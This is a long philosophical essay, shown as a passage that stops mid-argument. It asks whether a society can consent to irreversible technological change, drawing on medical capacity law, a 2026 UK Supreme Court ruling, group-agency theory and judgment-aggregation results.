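# Can a whole society have the capacity to consent to irreversible technological transformation?

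## Consent and decision-making capacity in medicine and law

Informed consent is permission that is valid because a capable person gave it voluntarily and with adequate understanding. Doctors in many countries need it before they do anything serious or permanent to a patient. For example, a surgeon must get a patient's agreement before amputating their feet. The agreement counts only if the patient has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians and courts have tests for capacity.

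Societies also go through permanent changes, and people sometimes say that a society agreed to one, or that nobody asked it. If a patient must pass a test before agreeing to an amputation, what test would a society have to pass before agreeing to a permanent change? To answer that, we first need to know what the medical test measures and what doctors use it for.

A technological transformation is irreversible, in the sense used here, if it alters the conditions of social life in a way that later decisions cannot undo, or can undo only with prohibitive harm or expense. A new speed limit does not qualify, because the legislature can repeal it. The release of an engineered gene that spreads by itself through a wild species probably does. A machine that anyone could in principle switch off might also qualify, if hospitals and food supplies depended on it so heavily that switching it off would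 be a catastrophe. Harm and expense come in degrees, so some cases will stay disputed. A permanent change can also be good, as when vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox.

### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. In its basic form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person agrees to let another do something to them, under a certain description. Cutting into someone's foot is ordinarily an assault, but a surgeon may do it with the patient's valid consent. Philosophers call this the moral "magic" of consent, after a 1996 article by the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. Consent covers only the act as described, so a patient who agreed to lose two toes has not agreed to lose a foot.

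Many health professionals work from a checklist of four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* sets out roughly like this:

- The patient has capacity.
- The doctor discloses the relevant information.
- The patient understands it.
- The patient makes a voluntary choice to accept or refuse.

Capacity is an ability, so a patient can have it and still not understand an operation, for instance because the surgeon explained it in a language the patient doesn't speak. Legal standards differ on how much the surgeon must disclose. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely moved away from a standard based on what doctors customarily tell patients. The rival standards require disclosure of what a reasonable patient, or the particular patient, would find pertinent.

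Voluntariness is a harder question. Most philosophers define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Lacking a decent alternative is not coercion under this definition, and a patient whose only other option is death can still consent to a harsh drug. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer have proposed that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removed the alternatives. On that view, when leaders say their society has no choice but to adopt a technology, it would be important to know who removed the other choices.

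Philosophers also disagree about why doctors need consent at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds problems with every standard answer. One answer is that consent protects patients, who usually know their own good better than the doctor does and care about it more. But this doesn't easily explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion when the patient may die without it. The more popular answer is that consent protects autonomy, or roughly self-rule. But a patient who refuses a useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding is hardly acting autonomously, and the surgeon still may not force it on him. A third answer appeals to the patient's body. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out that someone whose architect builds a bad house can move out, but nobody can move out of their body. An irreversible transformation of society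 is partly similar, since people who dislike it may have nowhere else to go.

Governments may not need the same kind of permission as surgeons. Changes to traffic rules affect deaths on a large scale, but hardly anyone thinks each driver has to sign a consent form. The purpose of consent may differ between medicine and politics. If it doesn't, one of the two practices is mistaken, because the tacit consent that some political theorists say citizens give their government would not be enough for most medical studies. The need for robust consent does seem to grow with an intervention's risk, the size of its impact, how much it depends on disputed values, and how far the person carrying it out has conflicts of interest and lacks supervision. An irreversible transformation could easily rank high on all of these. Traffic rules mostly don't, and a legislature can change them back, so they are weaker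 evidence than they seem that such a transformation could go ahead without robust consent.

### The four abilities

Nearly all theorists agree that capacity takes four abilities: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning with them, and expressing a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from a 1984 psychiatry article in which a patient seems to have some of these abilities but not others. An elderly woman with dementia has gangrenous feet. Her surgeons want to amputate, and they believe she is in real danger of dying if they don't. She can repeat this back to them, but she seems confused and disoriented, and she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

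She can certainly express a choice, and her choice is no. Some patients with locked-in syndrome can't do this. They may follow everything but have no way, not even a blink, to tell anyone what they want. She also has understanding, at least in the thin sense of grasping facts well enough to report them. Most commentators want somewhat more than that, but not very much more, because a demanding standard would disqualify many ordinary people.

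She seems to lack appreciation. She knows what the surgeons believe about her feet, but she doesn't believe it herself. Clinicians have to be careful, since disbelief is not always a symptom. A Christian Scientist who rejects what the doctor says because only prayer can heal is doing so on doctrinal grounds, which does not count as a failure of appreciation. The woman's disbelief, however, appears to come from losing touch with reality.

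In their 1989 book *Deciding for Others*, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock ask for a richer kind of appreciation, in which patients can imagine what it would be like to live in each possible future and use that in deciding. But psychologists have repeatedly found that most people predict poorly how future events will make them feel. A clinician who insisted on this ability would have to judge that a large share of healthy adults lack capacity. Citizens would presumably do no better at imagining life after a transformation that nobody has yet lived through.

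Reasoning is the vaguest of the four abilities. Writers mention consistency, drawing conclusions from premises, and weighing risks against benefits, but they don't specify how well a patient must do any of these. The woman with gangrene might reason well from a false premise. If her feet were going to heal, refusing amputation would be sensible, so a test of reasoning alone could miss the problem.

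Experts disagree more about whether the four abilities are enough for capacity than about whether they are necessary. The most widely used assessment tool, an interview called the MacCAT-T, comes from the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, whose theory defines capacity by these abilities. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart gave it to ten young women with anorexia nervosa, who scored about as well as healthy people. Most of them clearly meant to go on losing weight, and they told interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than their families or even staying alive. Many people feel sure that someone in this state cannot decide about her own treatment. Tan and her colleagues suggested that the illness had produced "pathological values". But doctors diagnose anorexia partly by the desire to be extremely thin, so saying that anorexia caused the desire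 explains little.

A person can pass every cognitive test and still want something that looks self-destructive to everyone else, and nobody has found an agreed solution to this problem. A capacity test is therefore unlikely to stop a society from making a terrible but well-informed choice.

### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

England and Wales have put their own version into statute. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person counts as unable to make a decision if any one of these is beyond them:

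- understanding the relevant information
- retaining it
- using or weighing it in the course of deciding
- communicating the decision, by any means at all

The details mostly favour the patient. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough, and the explanation has to suit the person, with pictures or simple language if those help. The relevant information includes the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of each option and of making no decision. For the woman with gangrene, both options could have irreversible consequences, because amputation would take her feet and keeping them could kill her.

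The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it focuses on how a person makes a decision. According to the notes, the fourth item is likely to matter for very few people, since even blinking an eye for yes or no counts as communication. The list does not name appreciation. Some researchers think "using" information covers it, because people don't use information they don't accept, but there is no consensus. If these researchers are right, the woman would fail at the third item.

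For a finding of incapacity, section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that the inability to make a decision result from an impairment or disturbance of "the mind or brain", which may be temporary. A healthy adult who cannot follow an explanation of reactor physics does not lack capacity under the Act. This requirement is hard to apply to a society, which has no brain and whose members may fail to understand a technology because the subject is hard or because the developers kept it secret. Neither cause would count as an impairment or disturbance under the Act. Someone who wanted to apply the test to a society would have to drop the requirement or replace it, perhaps with a breakdown of the institutions that are supposed to inform people.

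### Five assumptions behind modern practice

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to assume that a person has capacity unless it is shown otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to do so. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. These principles fit closely with five assumptions that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, underlie virtually all current work on decision-making capacity.

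One is that most ordinary adults must turn out to have capacity most of the time. This is a constraint on theories more than a discovery about people. If a theory implied that most adults lacked capacity, that alone would be reason to throw it out. The constraint works tolerably well in medicine, where a doctor can usually put the choice in plain words. For an irreversible transformation it leads to a puzzle. Suppose the right standard were so demanding that hardly anybody met it. Medicine would say that the standard must be wrong. One could equally conclude that nobody is in a position to consent. I don't think the medical literature can choose between these, 

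because doctors and lawyers adopted the constraint to protect each patient's freedom to run their own life, and a transformation changes everyone's life at once.

Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Commentary on Sections* rejects any appeal to a "theoretical ability to make decisions generally". A patient may be able to choose a diet but not to choose between two operations, or may be lucid between doses of a drug but muddled just after one. Clinicians once relied on a short general examination that included tasks such as counting back from 100 by sevens. They still use it as a rough check of orientation, but it no longer counts as a test of capacity. By the same rule, a society's capacity to consent has to be assessed for a particular technology at a particular time, rather than in general.

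The abilities that underlie decision-making capacity come in degrees, but the judgment of whether a patient has capacity is yes or no, because hospital staff need to know who has the final say over a decision such as an amputation.

Value neutrality is the assumption that unusual values are no evidence of incapacity. Doctors used to treat a refusal of good treatment as proof that the patient could not decide. They now look at how the patient reached the decision, which allows a dialysis patient who finds life on the machine unbearable to choose to die. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected with the case of a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it helped her before and nothing else has worked. Her choice follows from what she now cares about most, but Culver and Gert would still call it irrational by the standard of most reasonable people.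 Many theorists resist this because it would let majority values limit what everyone else may choose. The same worry applies to societies, since a community that turns down a profitable technology on religious grounds may still be capable of deciding.

Finally, a diagnosis does not determine whether a patient has capacity. Someone with schizophrenia or dementia may be able to make some or all decisions, so the assessor has to examine the patient's decision-making abilities directly. A sixth, more controversial idea is that a patient may need greater ability to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it.

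### When a patient lacks capacity

If the woman with gangrene lacks the capacity to refuse, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her, and the surgeons may then operate over her protests. In England and Wales the decision must be in her best interests. Her wishes still matter. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things after they can no longer reason about treatment, and that carers should help them pursue what they value now. Forced treatment may also fail if the patient won't cooperate, and a patient who will need care again may stop trusting the people who give it.

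According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient's "No" to an intervention in the body is often still a "No" when the patient lacks the capacity or information to give a valid "Yes". Similarly, a society's inability to consent to a transformation would not by itself entitle anyone to go ahead on its behalf. A society also has no obvious equivalent of the relative who might decide for a patient.

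### Consent without capacity: the 2026 judgment

On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court separated consent from capacity in the law on confining people in care. The case concerned adults who lack the capacity to decide where they live and what care they receive. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people legal safeguards against a "deprivation of liberty", which occurs only if, among other things, the person has not validly consented to the confinement. In the 2014 case *Cheshire West*, most of the justices had treated being under continuous supervision and not free to leave as the "acid test" of confinement. Lawyers generally took that decision to mean that a person without capacity could not validly consent.

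Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice that departed from *Cheshire West*. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously held that the minister could do so and overruled the earlier decision. They held that someone without legal capacity can still give valid consent to confinement. The person must have a basic awareness of the living arrangements, enough to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. The court added that nobody should infer consent where serious doubt remains, according to the key paragraphs reprinted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026).

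The threshold for this kind of consent is low. One of the people in the 2014 case, whom the courts call MEG, lived in a small residential home. She took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes physically restrained her. The justices nevertheless considered her happy enough there to count as consenting, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), an analysis by specialist barristers.

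The justices could separate capacity from valid consent because capacity in domestic law concerns whether a person can make a decision, while valid consent under Article 5 concerns how a person understands and experiences a situation. Valid consent helps to settle whether a deprivation of liberty has occurred. The European cases behind this idea of valid consent mostly involved people who had lost all legal capacity, typically because a court had appointed a guardian. Someone who has lost that status may still understand where they are living. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers are uneasy about extending this reasoning to people who have failed a functional test of their capacity to make the very decision at issue. Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, had pressed the same distinction between legal status and functional capacity in court.

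The ruling's scope is narrow. The justices distinguished valid consent in this sense from a waiver of Convention rights, which must be free and fully informed. The ruling also leaves domestic consent law unchanged. If a person lacks capacity for a decision, nobody may infer consent, and someone must decide in the person's best interests, so the woman with gangrene could not authorize her amputation by appearing happy with it.

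Even so, people whom the ruling places outside Article 5 can lose legal representation, legal aid without a means test, and an independent assessment of their best interests. By the barristers' figures, there were 365,000 requests for authorization in the year before the judgment, compared with an original official estimate of 21,000. The constitutional lawyer Craig Wells, in *The Discipline of Reasons* (2026), writes that the court arguably permitted a violation of the guarantee, dating from Magna Carta, against detention except by the law of the land. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026), in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, told staff that compliance is not automatically consent and warned them about sedation, fear of consequences and the wish not to be a burden. It suggested they ask, "how do we know what this individual actually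 understands and wants?"

Contentment is at least relevant evidence in a care home, because the resident is already living in the arrangement and can object to it later. It is much weaker evidence about an amputation, because the patient has to judge a future she has not experienced and cannot reverse the decision. A public that seems comfortable with a technology it already uses is closer to MEG's position than to that of a patient who has weighed an operation and agreed to it. Its comfort may justify leaving the present arrangement alone for now, but it does not authorize a permanent change that people do not yet understand.

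## Whether a society can make a decision of its own

A clinician assesses the capacity of one patient, but it is unclear whether a society is a single decision-maker that could be assessed in the same way. People often talk as if it were, saying that a country accepted a technology or that the public wants it. Such statements sometimes describe an act of government, and sometimes only summarize what a few thousand separate people told a pollster. In the second case, there may have been no collective decision for a capacity test to examine.

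### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes their three conditions for agency: an agent has states that represent how things are, as beliefs do; it has states that motivate it, as desires do; and it can process these states and act on them. None of this requires a brain, so a company or a church could in principle qualify.

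In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) gives the example of a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It counts as an agent, though a very limited one, because it adjusts its movements to the size and position of each bottle. People can act together without forming an agent in this sense, as when strangers on a beach make a human chain to reach a drowning child. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done if the strangers had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful people might have come up with.

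A company or a court has procedures that settle such questions, at least roughly, and that keep working when the staff change. These procedures make it a group agent, which is a group organized so that it can hold views and act on them as a single unit. If new evidence suggested that a technology was dangerous, a court or a regulator would have some way to consider the evidence and revise its position. A mere population has no such procedure and is closer to the people on the beach.

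Pettit adds that the members of a human group agent must knowingly go along with what the group asks of them, but they need not do so voluntarily. Someone who takes a job because the alternative is starvation is still part of the company. A group can therefore be a perfectly good agent even if its members had no decent alternative to taking part. Consent is more demanding because it must be voluntary.

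### Consistent voters, inconsistent public

Perhaps a population could turn itself into an agent by voting. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could agree to treat the majority's view on each question as the group's view. But majority views on different questions can contradict one another.

Suppose three people have to decide about a technology. They all accept the same rule, which is to authorize it if it is safe enough and everyone will get a fair share of the gains, and otherwise not to. They vote like this:

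| | Is it safe enough? | Will everyone get a fair share? | Authorize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter follows the rule correctly, but the group decides by two votes to one that the technology is safe, that the gains will be fair, and that the technology should not go ahead. This happens because only voter 1 believes both that the technology is safe and that the gains will be fair.

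The legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager found this pattern in courts. On a panel of three judges, one majority can find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, yet a majority can still find that the defendant owes nothing. Pettit generalized the pattern to any group that reasons together and called it the discursive dilemma (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*).

A group's votes on the reasons for a decision can conflict even more sharply with its vote on the decision itself. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do it if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though each premise passes by two votes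 to one.

The reverse can also happen when either of two reasons would be enough. Suppose one voter thinks a technology will cure diseases but won't raise incomes, a second thinks the opposite, and a third thinks it will do neither. The first two vote to authorize it and win, but a majority rejects each reason, so the public has approved the technology without accepting either one.

Reasoning, one of the four abilities, requires some consistency. Each voter in the table meets this requirement, but the majority judgments contradict one another. No voter has made a mistake, so a better explanation would not remove the contradiction, although a pollster might read the results as public confusion. If a single patient gave the same three answers, the doctor could point out the contradiction and the patient could reconsider. A group can reconsider only if it has some arrangement for noticing contradictions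 and dealing with them.

### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the obvious cure. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules has the same problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, together with the claim that both are true and its negation. They ask for the group's judgments to be as rational as each member's. The judgments should be complete, so that the group accepts either each claim or its negation. They should be consistent, so that the group never accepts both. And they should be deductively closed, which means that the group accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it has accepted. They then put three conditions on the procedure:

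- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view, so swapping two members' views leaves the result unchanged.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

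No procedure can satisfy all of these and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many people accept it. In the table, two voters accept that the technology is safe, two accept that it is fair, and two accept that it is not both safe and fair. The group must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that the technology is both safe and fair, and therefore that it is safe, which it did not accept. The result also holds for larger groups. For odd numbers, List and Pettit add pairs of voters who disagree about everything, which keeps the three counts equal. For even numbers, they construct a tie between "both" and "not both".

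Systematicity is the easiest condition to attack. Mongin writes that little recommends it except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorists replaced it with a weaker condition, independence. Under independence, the group's judgment on a claim depends only on members' judgments on that claim, but the rule may differ from claim to claim. Independence is easier to defend because it stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the verdict on one claim by adding or removing others.

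Weakening the condition doesn't help much. When the claims on an agenda have enough logical links between them, a procedure can satisfy independence, follow the members whenever they are unanimous and always give complete and consistent results only by being a dictatorship, in which one person's judgments always become the group's. The court case has enough links once the legal rule is itself one of the claims under judgment, and the technology case has the same structure.

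These theorems show what can happen, but not how often real publics hold contradictory majority views. The problem doesn't arise when the same people make up the majority on every question. The theorems also treat judgments as all-or-nothing, so a voter who is 70 percent sure that a technology is safe has to judge it either safe or unsafe.

### What the ways out cost

Real groups do reach consistent decisions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. They can vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. In the table, this procedure authorizes the technology although two of the three voters oppose it. In the employees' case, it imposes a sacrifice that nobody wants. It does give the group reasons for its decision, which matter a great deal to courts. But people often disagree about which claims are the premises. Someone might be surer that a technology should not go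 ahead than of anything about its safety, and might reason backwards from that conclusion.

If members vote only on the conclusion, they have the final say over what happens, and in the table they block the technology. But the group may then have no reasons it can state. This seems more serious if the group approves the technology than if it refuses, because incoherent approval is a poor basis for doing something permanent. A public's incoherent refusal may still be enough to withhold permission, like the refusal of a patient who lacks capacity.

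Groups can also vote on issues in order and let earlier votes bind later ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes for lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must then decide in September whether to cut other spending. The result can depend on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order may be choosing the outcome. If the three voters vote first on safety and then on fairness, they are committed to authorizing the technology. If they vote first on authorization, which fails, and then agree that the technology is safe, they have to conclude that the gains will be unfair, although two of them think they will be fair.

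Pettit prefers a more flexible version, which he calls a straw-vote procedure. The members vote on each issue as it comes up and check whether the result fits with their earlier votes. If it doesn't, they find the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to give up, which can be the new vote or any earlier one. But if the members can't agree, the group may have to dissolve. It is also hard to see how millions of people could hold the discussion without delegating it.

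Delegation gives up anonymity, at least in part. The extreme case is a dictator. More often, members let directors or a committee keep the group's views consistent, but retain some right of appeal. Pettit also suggests that a committee could draw up consistent packages of views and let the members choose between them. This wouldn't help our three voters, because each favours a different package and the vote would be a three-way tie.

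A group can raise the threshold instead. If it votes on *k* claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, then requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees that it won't contradict itself. For three claims that is more than two thirds, and for ten, more than nine tenths. Nothing in the table would pass. List and Pettit worry that such a group would be in "suspended animation", unable to decide most things. This is less of a drawback than usual for a permanent change, because the default without consent is not to go ahead, as with surgery. However, such a group also couldn't decide to stop a company that went ahead without asking.

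Members' views could also become more alike. Suppose people can be lined up so that, on every claim, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. If the number of people is odd, the majority judgments will match those of the person in the middle, and so they will be consistent. Our three voters cannot be lined up this way. Discussion might bring a real public closer to such an ordering, but no procedure can guarantee it. A group might also tolerate its contradictions, but its judgments would then be little use as a guide to action.

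### Whether group agents are fictions

A sceptic may say that talk of group views is a figure of speech, because only individuals think. On this view, "the company believes" is shorthand for what certain people in the company believe, and "the public wants" for what many people want.

Pettit's answer draws on the discursive dilemma. Whichever vote our three voters give up to become consistent, the group ends up with a view that two of the three reject, so we can't read the group's views off its members' views issue by issue. Pettit concludes that such a group has to form a mind of its own. He also points out that groups can commit themselves. A person who fails to act as announced can say that they misjudged what they wanted. A company can't use this excuse, because its authorized spokesperson's words create the intention.

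This answer doesn't require anything mysterious, because the members still do all the acting, and Pettit insists that they remain ultimately in charge. A sceptic could describe everything in terms of individuals following rules, but would have to include the rules, which an assessment of the group's capacity would examine anyway. The answer covers only organized groups, so "the public wants" may still be shorthand. It also complicates consent, because the more a group has a mind of its own, the less we can infer from its decision about whether its members agree.

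### Whether the state decides for the people

A state has the organization that a population lacks. Pettit counts states as group agents, and we ordinarily say that India signed the Paris climate treaty. So one might reply that a society can decide about a technology because its state can.

For a society to consent through its state, the state's decision has to be the people's decision too. Hobbes thought a group could accept one spokesperson, whose word would then count as the group's. Pettit notes that the result might be better described as one powerful person who gets everyone else to carry out that person's wishes. A group can evidently be organized and obedient without making a decision of its own.

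In *We the People*, the philosophers Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith ask whether citizens are part of the agent that acts when a state goes to war or signs a treaty. One thinks that in liberal democracies the state is usually the whole polity, including voters, and the other thinks it usually isn't. By "polity" they mean everyone who can vote and has the basic civil and political liberties, along with the legislature, executive and judiciary. In many countries this excludes children and prisoners, who would also have to live with an irreversible transformation.

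Much of their disagreement is about control. Voters rarely decide which options a government considers, although pressure groups and movements can change what counts as mainstream over decades. Voters don't usually choose between the options either. But they may have what Pettit calls editorial control. A newspaper editor who seldom touches the articles still influences them, because the journalists know the editor could step in. Officials who fear losing the next election are in a similar position to those journalists.

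Editorial control is weaker when a decision is irreversible. Fear of losing office may still restrain officials before they act, but afterwards voters can't undo the change by replacing the government. Slow influence over the political mainstream doesn't help either if the whole decision takes place within one term of office.

Collins and Lawford-Smith also consider unity. Citizens share few substantial goals, and a procedure in which they give and hear reasons does more to unite them than one that only counts opposing votes. One voter has only a minuscule chance of changing what the state does, and the two philosophers disagree about whether that is enough influence. They agree that the case for identifying the polity with the state is stronger where officials have less discretion and where decisions come out of public deliberation, and both think Switzerland qualifies. The same considerations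 could presumably distinguish between two decisions by one state. A ministry that approves a technology on secret advice has a weaker claim to speak for the people than a legislature that approves it after years of public argument.

Even if a society can make a decision of its own, that would only make its citizens part-authors of the decision, which is different from agreeing to it. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, which Collins and Lawford-Smith cite, a mother hands one of her children to a Nazi guard. She authors the act, but the guard forces the choice on her.

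In Pettit's own account, the people's power to resist the state is what ties it to them. According to a review titled *Philip Pettit*, he argues in his 2023 book *The State* that a state should act as a single agent with one voice, but should divide its powers and let citizens contest and countervail its decisions. In *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy*, he accordingly rejects the populist idea that one elected leader or body should hold all authority in the people's name. He thinks popular sovereignty fits better with a constitution that has many centres of power and shares power fairly equally among citizens. If he is right, it matters a great deal when citizens can challenge a decision to use an irreversible technology. Citizens who can go to court only after a self-spreading gene has been released cannot countervail the decision. A state that gives them no earlier chance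 still has the recognized authority to approve the release, but it would be hard to describe this as the people's consent.

### Humanity as a decision-maker

An engineered gene that spreads through a wild species won't stop at a border, so the relevant society may be larger than any state. *International Representation* (Pettit, 2023) describes two extreme views of what a people is. On the first, a people is the organized polity, and only state officials can speak for it. On the second, it is only a populace, and different bodies may represent different aspects of it, but they risk taking on inconsistent responsibilities. Humanity as a whole has no officials, so only the second view could apply to it.

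Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that humanity can do things but can't decide to do them. On this account, a group is an agent only if there is a commitment to reaching a consistent set of beliefs and preferences for the group as a whole, and humanity has no such commitment. Humanity can still make the Earth uninhabitable, even if nobody plans it or thinks about it, because each person can play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably have that result.

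Collins argues that humanity does not make a decision of its own just because every person makes the same one. Suppose everyone alive decided to help halt climate change. That would be billions of decisions, each under the control of the person who made it, and calling it humanity's decision would explain nothing further. Debate doesn't change this, since people who persuade one another still decide for themselves. Conditional promises don't change it either. If a driver resolves to turn left only if the car in front does, the two drivers have not made a group decision, and the driver in front may know nothing about the other's resolution.

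Collins concludes that humanity has no obligations, because it cannot make decisions and only something that can make decisions can have obligations. If aliens used a giant loudspeaker to command humanity to halt climate change, the command would not help any individual listener work out what to do. Other philosophers disagree, including Felix Pinkert, who holds that people can share an obligation whenever they are jointly able to fulfil it. But whoever is right about obligations, consent is more clearly a kind of decision, so Collins's claim that humanity cannot make decisions still applies to it. Humanity may therefore be able to transform itself irreversibly without being able to consent to the change.

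The lack of a group decision might not matter if every person alive separately gave permission for a technology, but in practice some people will say no.

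## Whether a majority can consent for everyone

A patient can stop an operation by refusing it, even if every doctor thinks the refusal is a mistake. A citizen who objects to a new power station can write letters, vote and perhaps sue, but the company will build it anyway if the authorities have followed the rules. Most people accept both practices. As with the power station, a majority that approved an irreversible technology would be acting without the permission of everyone who voted against it, unless the majority's permission can somehow count as theirs.

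### Hansson's objections

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that informed consent does not work for groups. Writers on engineering, land use and business have tried to borrow the idea from medicine, but Hansson argues that they cannot say precisely enough who has to consent. A surgeon knows which patient has to consent, but the builder of a chemical plant can't list everyone who will breathe its fumes, and may not be able to identify the victims even decades later. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a substance that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Among a thousand exposed people, about fifteen will get the disease instead of ten, but no one can tell which of the fifteen would have stayed healthy without the substance.

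This problem seems solvable. A surgeon doesn't know in advance which patient will react badly to the anaesthetic either, so the surgeon asks every patient for consent. A developer could likewise ask everyone at risk. For a change to a whole society, that would mean asking everyone in it, at least if we know who belongs to it.

Vetoes are harder to deal with. If everyone's actual consent were necessary, Hansson writes, you could forbid anyone to drive in your town, because every car slightly increases your risk of dying in an accident. Your neighbour could forbid you to heat your house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". One could exempt very small probabilities of harm, but Hansson doubts that a theory of individual rights can supply the cutoff. The philosopher Robert Nozick had pointed out that traditional theories of rights count even the theft of a pin as a violation.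 Since these theories set no minimum size for certain harms, it is hard to see how they could set a minimum probability for possible ones.

Requiring everyone's consent for everyday things like cars and stoves would make ordinary life impossible, but the rule might still be workable for a few rare and permanent decisions. However, a patient who refuses an amputation mainly decides what happens to the patient, while a citizen who vetoes a power station also decides whether the neighbours have electricity. If one person could block a technology that would cure a common cancer, they would be deciding for everyone who has the disease.

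A formal veto may not protect dissenters much. In some committees any member can block a proposal, but the political scientist Eva Krick calls this power a myth in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus* (2017). She describes such groups as deciding by "tacit consent", where members let a proposal pass by keeping quiet.

Hansson's main complaint is that consent comes too late. By the time anyone asks the public, the company has chosen the technology, the size and the site, and people can only accept or reject the result. They can't propose a smaller power station or insulating houses instead. Hansson would rather have the public take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

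In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, the philosopher Lotte Asveld (2006) similarly concludes that consent to technology would require a wider debate than consent to treatment, but that each individual's answer should be less decisive. Her argument compares the aims of the two fields. Patients mostly agree with their doctors that health is worth pursuing, so a consent form doesn't need to raise the matter. Technologies, however, serve many aims, and people dispute them. For example, opponents of antennas for third-generation mobile phones complained that the old network was good enough for messages and that the new one was a luxury. A consent form listing the antennas' health risks would not have addressed this complaint.

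These arguments show that asking for consent at the end is not enough, but it may still be necessary. A public could help design a proposal and still have the right to refuse it.

Hansson does allow for consent where a company deals with people individually, such as customers and employees. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, accept that informed consent doesn't suit collective exposure and examine the individual cases. They focus on nanomaterials, substances engineered on a minute scale, whose hazards toxicologists had not agreed on. They argue that whether consent is valid depends partly on how much one party relies on the other, how close the two are, and whether they share interests. A worker who can't afford to lose the job, for instance, can't easily refuse exposure to dust in the workshop. As a technology spreads, it can also come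 to affect people who refuse it. Nobody has to buy a car, but someone who doesn't own one still has to live in a city that planners rebuilt for cars.

### A say that matches the stake

The philosopher Jukka Varelius has defended collective informed consent against the objection about vetoes. Varelius concedes that a veto is not always appropriate. Suppose you own land that means nothing to you, and other people can survive only by using it. Your ownership would hardly entitle you to refuse. But Varelius maintains that vetoes are appropriate in some group decisions, and that in the rest, each person should have a say in proportion to their interest in the decision. A family whose home a dam would flood would then have much more say than a household whose electricity would get slightly cheaper. Varelius also considers compensating people whose interests the group infringes, and answers the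 complaint that this could be too expensive by saying that efficiency should arguably not come before morality.

This may well be a fairer way to decide, but it is hard to see why it still counts as consent. If the family loses, their house will be flooded even though they refused. That may be permissible for some other reason, but they haven't consented to it. Varelius makes a good case that a group can inform people and give weight to their answers without giving each of them a veto, but anyone who thinks of consent as a power to refuse will say that this is no longer consent.

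The proposal also gives little guidance about the largest changes. If a technology would alter nearly everything for nearly everyone, their stakes are enormous and roughly equal. If a stake of that size earns a veto, the stalemate returns because almost anyone could block the change. If it doesn't, each person gets a vote of about the same weight, as in an ordinary election.

### Three meanings of group consent

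Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "group consent" itself. *Group consent* (2018), a chapter by the philosopher Anna Deplazes-Zemp in a handbook on the ethics of consent, distinguishes corporate, collective and participatory interpretations. These have rather different implications for someone who disagrees with the group.

On the corporate interpretation, the group is an entity that may have moral standing of its own. If it is also a group agent, it can presumably give permission much as a company signs a contract, and a dissenter is like an outvoted shareholder. But a majority of shareholders can decide only the company's affairs, so they can't vote to sell another shareholder's kidney. Corporate consent to a transformation would therefore cover only what belongs to the society as a whole, such as public land, and people could reasonably deny that this includes their livelihoods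 or the genes of wild animals.

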